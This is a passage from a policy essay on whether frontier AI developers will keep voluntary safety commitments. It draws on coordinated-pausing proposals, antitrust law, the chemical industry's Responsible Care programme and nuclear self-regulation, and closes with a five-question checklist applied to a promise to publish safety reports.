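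A developer also has reason to be cautious because its own accidents could harm it, especially where courts would make it pay for the damage. This incentive works for accidents the company can afford. Basu reports that, in a leaked prospectus, Anthropic sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company worth $2 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability would be far too weak. Insurers could demand safety tests before selling cover, but they have almost no past claims on which to base prices, so they would probably exclude the largest losses.

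The small number of developers should make agreement easier. It doesn't remove the need for one, since even two racing companies have a 53% probability of catastrophe in Gan's model. Competition law is also an obstacle that media companies mostly avoided, because agreeing on a file format restricts competition much less than agreeing to delay a product. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities:

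- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails.
- A law requires the tests and the pause.

Lawfare explains that the purely voluntary version raises little antitrust concern because American antitrust law targets agreements. Versions in which companies bind one another would do more to solve the prisoner's dilemma but carry more legal risk. So even companies that all wanted to slow down might need a law, or at least official permission, to do it together.

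Governments can also apply pressure without a safety law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The expected penalty pL is therefore above zero even where no statute sets one. But a company that doesn't know what would prompt the government to act has little reason to adopt any particular safeguard.

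### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has already tested whether reputation and peer pressure are enough. In the 1980s a series of accidents, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal that killed thousands, damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

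*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size making similar products.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They concluded that some companies probably joined for the reputational protection without doing the work, much like the nominal members of a provenance coalition.

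The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the programme. A study like this one would be very hard to do for frontier AI, because there is no comparable long-running public record of harmful incidents and there are few similar companies outside the commitments.

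To remedy this, the association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on members' emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. Certification may still have had effects too small or too uneven to detect.

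One likely reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures and left each company to decide how much to pollute. If certifiers check those procedures, a company can pass without cutting its emissions. AI evaluators face the same risk when they check a developer against its own framework. They can confirm that the developer ran its tests and followed its rules, even if those rules allow too much danger.

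The American nuclear industry did better, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox cite. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants with the backing of a government regulator. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry had few companies, as frontier AI does, but regulation limited competition between them, while AI companies have no such limit. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does and have no stake in excusing it. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be informed enough, but they can't order the company to do anything.

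### Where safety promises would stall

Safety promises will probably stall at somewhat different points from provenance standards. Provenance stalled where marks had to pass between companies and where labels might shrink a company's audience. A safety promise is more likely to stall when tests find a danger and the company has to delay something valuable. Before that point, companies can write frameworks, run tests and publish results on their own.

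Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks is the best counterexample to the claim that competition always prevents voluntary restraint, since the delay was a real sacrifice that no law required. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But Anthropic asked for legislation in the essay that discussed the delay. In June it had warned, in a passage that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly quotes OpenAI as saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

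The argument therefore still holds for promises that burden a signatory more than they benefit it. Recruiting more signatories to such promises does not replace a common rule.

### A checklist for judging a safety commitment

Five questions help to predict whether a company will keep a voluntary commitment:

1. **Who must act?** List the companies whose participation the promise needs, and the event that obliges them to act.
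2. **What is observable?** Find something an outsider could check without the company's help.
3. **Who loses?** Estimate the cost of keeping the promise, including what rivals gain if they don't make it.
4. **Who can enforce it?** Name a person or body that can impose a consequence the company would notice.
5. **What triggers a law?** Decide in advance what failure would show that the voluntary approach isn't working.

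Suppose the leading developers promise to publish a safety report on every new frontier model no later than the day they release it.

Each developer can keep this promise without relying on a long chain of other companies. The difficulty is defining "release". If the promise is loosely worded, a developer could avoid it by arguing, as Google did about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, that a model the public can already use is only experimental. A better version would apply as soon as anyone outside the company, other than appointed testers, can use the model.

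Anyone can easily compare the report's date with the release date, but judging whether its conclusions are right requires expertise and usually confidential evidence. A company could therefore keep the promise with a report that contains little information, so the promise should also specify which test results the report must include.

The developer loses some staff time and may have to delay the launch until the report is ready. A rival that skips the report could launch first, though probably by weeks at most. If b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the tipping share is 50% even with no network benefit or legal penalty, so a promise like this could spread voluntarily once half of a company's rivals had adopted it. These numbers are again illustrative, but the developer plainly gives up far less than it would by withholding a model.

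California's attorney general can already enforce a similar duty against large developers under SB 53. Elsewhere, a cloud company that resells AI models could refuse to offer any model that lacks a report, which would work much faster than a lawsuit. It would also have to apply the rule to its own models.

Two late reports from leading developers within a year would have been a reasonable trigger for a law. Google and xAI together would have met it by August 2025, a few months before SB 53 took effect. A trigger for stricter rules on what the reports contain is harder to design. If it depended on outside reviewers finding a report's conclusions unsupported, METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report would count towards it, but a company could avoid it by never letting reviewers see its evidence. The trigger should therefore also count a refusal to allow an outside review as a failure.
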